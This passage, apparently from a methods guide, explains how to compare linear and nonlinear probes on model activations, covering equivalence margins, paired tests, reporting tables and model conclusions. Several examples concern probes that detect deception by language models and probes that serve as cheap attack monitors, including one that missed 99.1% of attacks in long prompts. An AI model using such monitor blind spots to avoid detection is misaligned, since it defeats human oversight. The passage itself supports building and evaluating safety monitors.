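Li and colleagues tested whether their combined baseline was about as good as each kind of output information alone, using a non-inferiority margin of 0.02 in AUROC that they fixed before their main analysis used the true labels. On multiple choice, the baseline scored 0.0059 below the generation signals, but it passed because the lower bound on the difference was −0.0112. It failed when they tested the identifiers in blocks, which gave a lower bound of −0.0229. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the 0.02 margin externally.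 A team building a monitor could derive a margin from the number of extra missed attacks it would accept.

Narrower equivalence margins require larger test sets. If two equally accurate classifiers disagree on 7.5% of items, as in the example, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 2 percentage points requires about 1,600 independent items, and a margin of 1 point requires about 6,400.

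### Comparing probes across many concepts

Researchers who test probes on many concepts can pair the results by concept. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, did this for three image models. They trained linear SVMs, L2 logistic regression, RBF SVMs and TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to make predictions from tables, on final-layer activations. They did not test forests or boosted trees. The statistical comparison covered 39 face attributes, such as smiling, from the CelebA dataset and four visual artefacts from ISIC, a set of skin-lesion images.

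They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the difference between two probes' AUROCs for each concept, ranks these differences by size, ignoring their sign, and compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones.

Zaigrajew and colleagues report no significant gap between the two linear probes and the two nonlinear ones, but their p-values only partly support this. On CelebA, 3 of the 12 comparisons have p-values below 0.05, and two of these remain significant after dividing the threshold by 12.

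No comparison on ISIC could have been significant. Its four concepts allow only 2⁴ = 16 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16 = 0.125. A probe built from sparse autoencoder latents had this p-value in every ISIC comparison. On the image model DINOv2, its average AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.91 for the nonlinear probes, but the test had too few concepts for this gap to be significant.

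The size of the gaps is more informative. With DINOv2 on CelebA, the two linear and two nonlinear probes all had an average AUROC of 0.88, so the averages differ by less than 0.01. Two of the four comparisons were still significant because the test can detect small differences if they are consistent enough. Zaigrajew and colleagues could have set a margin of 0.02 in advance and tested whether the average gaps fell within it. Averages can hide larger gaps on single concepts, so the difference for each concept is worth publishing too.

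### Choices outside the classifier

The prompts used to build the training data can matter a great deal. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 logistic regression probes to detect deception by Google's Gemma-2-9B. They showed the model the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be deceptive, and trained each probe to tell which instruction it had received. They then measured how much of the variation in AUROC came from each of their choices, and repeated the analysis on a larger Llama model:

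| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the two instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens to pool | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on the options that Natarajan and colleagues tried. They compared only three layers on Gemma, so a wider range might have increased the layer's share. They also used only logistic regression, so we can't tell from their results how much the choice of classifier family would matter by comparison. But a ranking of families based on one pair of instructions might not hold for another, so researchers should publish the instructions and repeat the comparison with different wording.

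The probe trained with the default instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. On one dataset of lies told under pressure, the default probe scored 0.374, and a probe trained with instructions about that kind of lie scored 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues chose the second probe by its score on that dataset, so 0.697 is probably somewhat too high.

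A comparison should also report how its thresholds were chosen. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted error on validation data, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. A team with other priorities might choose different weights and rank the same probes differently.

A single weighted score can also hide a serious failure. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe with mean pooling on short prompts. Its overall test error was 6.18%, but it missed 99.1% of the attacks in long prompts. Readers can see this only because they published the error rate for each kind of prompt.

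Researchers should report the number of positive examples separately from the total. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that training on all the ordinary emails helped when they had 1 to 10 spam emails, but with 50 to 150 the average gain in AUROC was 0.000. The total number of training examples would be nearly the same in both cases, because most of the examples were ordinary emails.

### What to report

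Baselines show how much of a score depends on the activations. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) gives a useful set of them for classifying texts by ten emotions:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Logistic regression on token embeddings, before the first layer | 54.5% |
| Logistic regression on weighted word counts | 54.6% |
| L2 logistic regression on layer 11 | 63.6% |

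The probe at layer 11 is 53.6 points better than guessing but only 9.0 points better than a word-count baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts only the margin over the strongest baseline as evidence about the model's internals. This margin can be very small. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a word-count classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probes on Gemma-3-12B, and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama-3.1-8B.

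A full report of a comparison would cover the following:

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Data | Source of the labels; number of examples, groups and positives in each split |
| Features | Model, layer, token positions, pooling and number of coordinates |
| Preprocessing | Scaling, PCA and column selection, and the rows used to fit them |
| Search | Ranges, number of settings and seeds, and any best values at the edge of a range |
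| Classifiers | Every family tried, including the ones that did badly |
| Ranking | AUROC, with paired intervals for the differences |
| Probabilities | Log loss and Brier score before and after the same recalibration; a reliability plot |
| Baselines | Text alone, each suspected confound alone, and shuffled labels |
| New data | AUROC, and error rates at the original threshold, on at least one other source |
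| Cost | Time for tuning and training; time and memory per prompt |

A reliability plot takes the bins used to compute the expected calibration error and plots each bin's share of positives against its average predicted probability. The points for a well-calibrated probe lie close to the diagonal. Printing the number of examples in each bin helps readers ignore bins that are far from the diagonal only by chance.

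The compute needed to run a probe varies widely between families. For one activation with 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications, while an RBF SVM with 1,000 support vectors needs about four million. Both need little compute compared with running a second language model as a monitor. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes use less than a ten-thousandth as much compute as such a monitor. Training can take more compute than running the probe, and they needed 22 times as much to train on long prompts as on short ones.

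The main results can go in one table, with the sample sizes, layer and margin stated above it:

| Method | Settings tried | AUROC | Difference from logistic regression (95% interval) | Log loss | Brier score | AUROC on new data | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounds only | | | | | | | |
| Text only | | | | | | | |
| Logistic regression | | | – | | | | |
| Linear SVM | | | | | | | |
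| RBF SVM | | | | | | | |
| Random forest | | | | | | | |
| Boosted trees | | | | | | | |
| MLP | | | | | | | |

### Model sentences for four outcomes

The conclusion should be limited to what the comparison tested. These examples use invented figures and assume a margin of 0.02 in AUROC, set in advance.

- If the linear probe does equally well: "Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.910 and the best nonlinear probe, an RBF SVM, had 0.915 (difference −0.005, 95% interval −0.013 to 0.003). The intervals for the other nonlinear probes were also above −0.02. The label is therefore linearly available at layer 16 on this dataset, relative to the probes tested."
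- If the linear probe does better: "Logistic regression had a higher AUROC than every nonlinear probe, and its lead over the closest one, XGBoost, was 0.030 (0.018 to 0.042). The label is linearly available on this dataset. The nonlinear probes may still have missed a signal that they would find with more data or better tuning."
- If a nonlinear probe does better: "The RBF SVM had an AUROC 0.040 higher than the best linear probe (0.026 to 0.054), and a wider search for both did not close the gap. The SVM found a signal that the linear probes missed. A different label or more training data might allow a linear probe to find it, so this result doesn't show that the model stores the property nonlinearly."
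- If every probe fails on new data: "All five probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on held-out prompts from the training source, but only 0.52 to 0.58 on prompts from a second source. They may have learned a shortcut in the training data. The activations could still contain the property, and training on both sources and testing on a third would help to find out."

The last example describes a loss of ranking. If accuracy falls on the new data but AUROC stays high, the conclusion should instead be that the threshold did not transfer.
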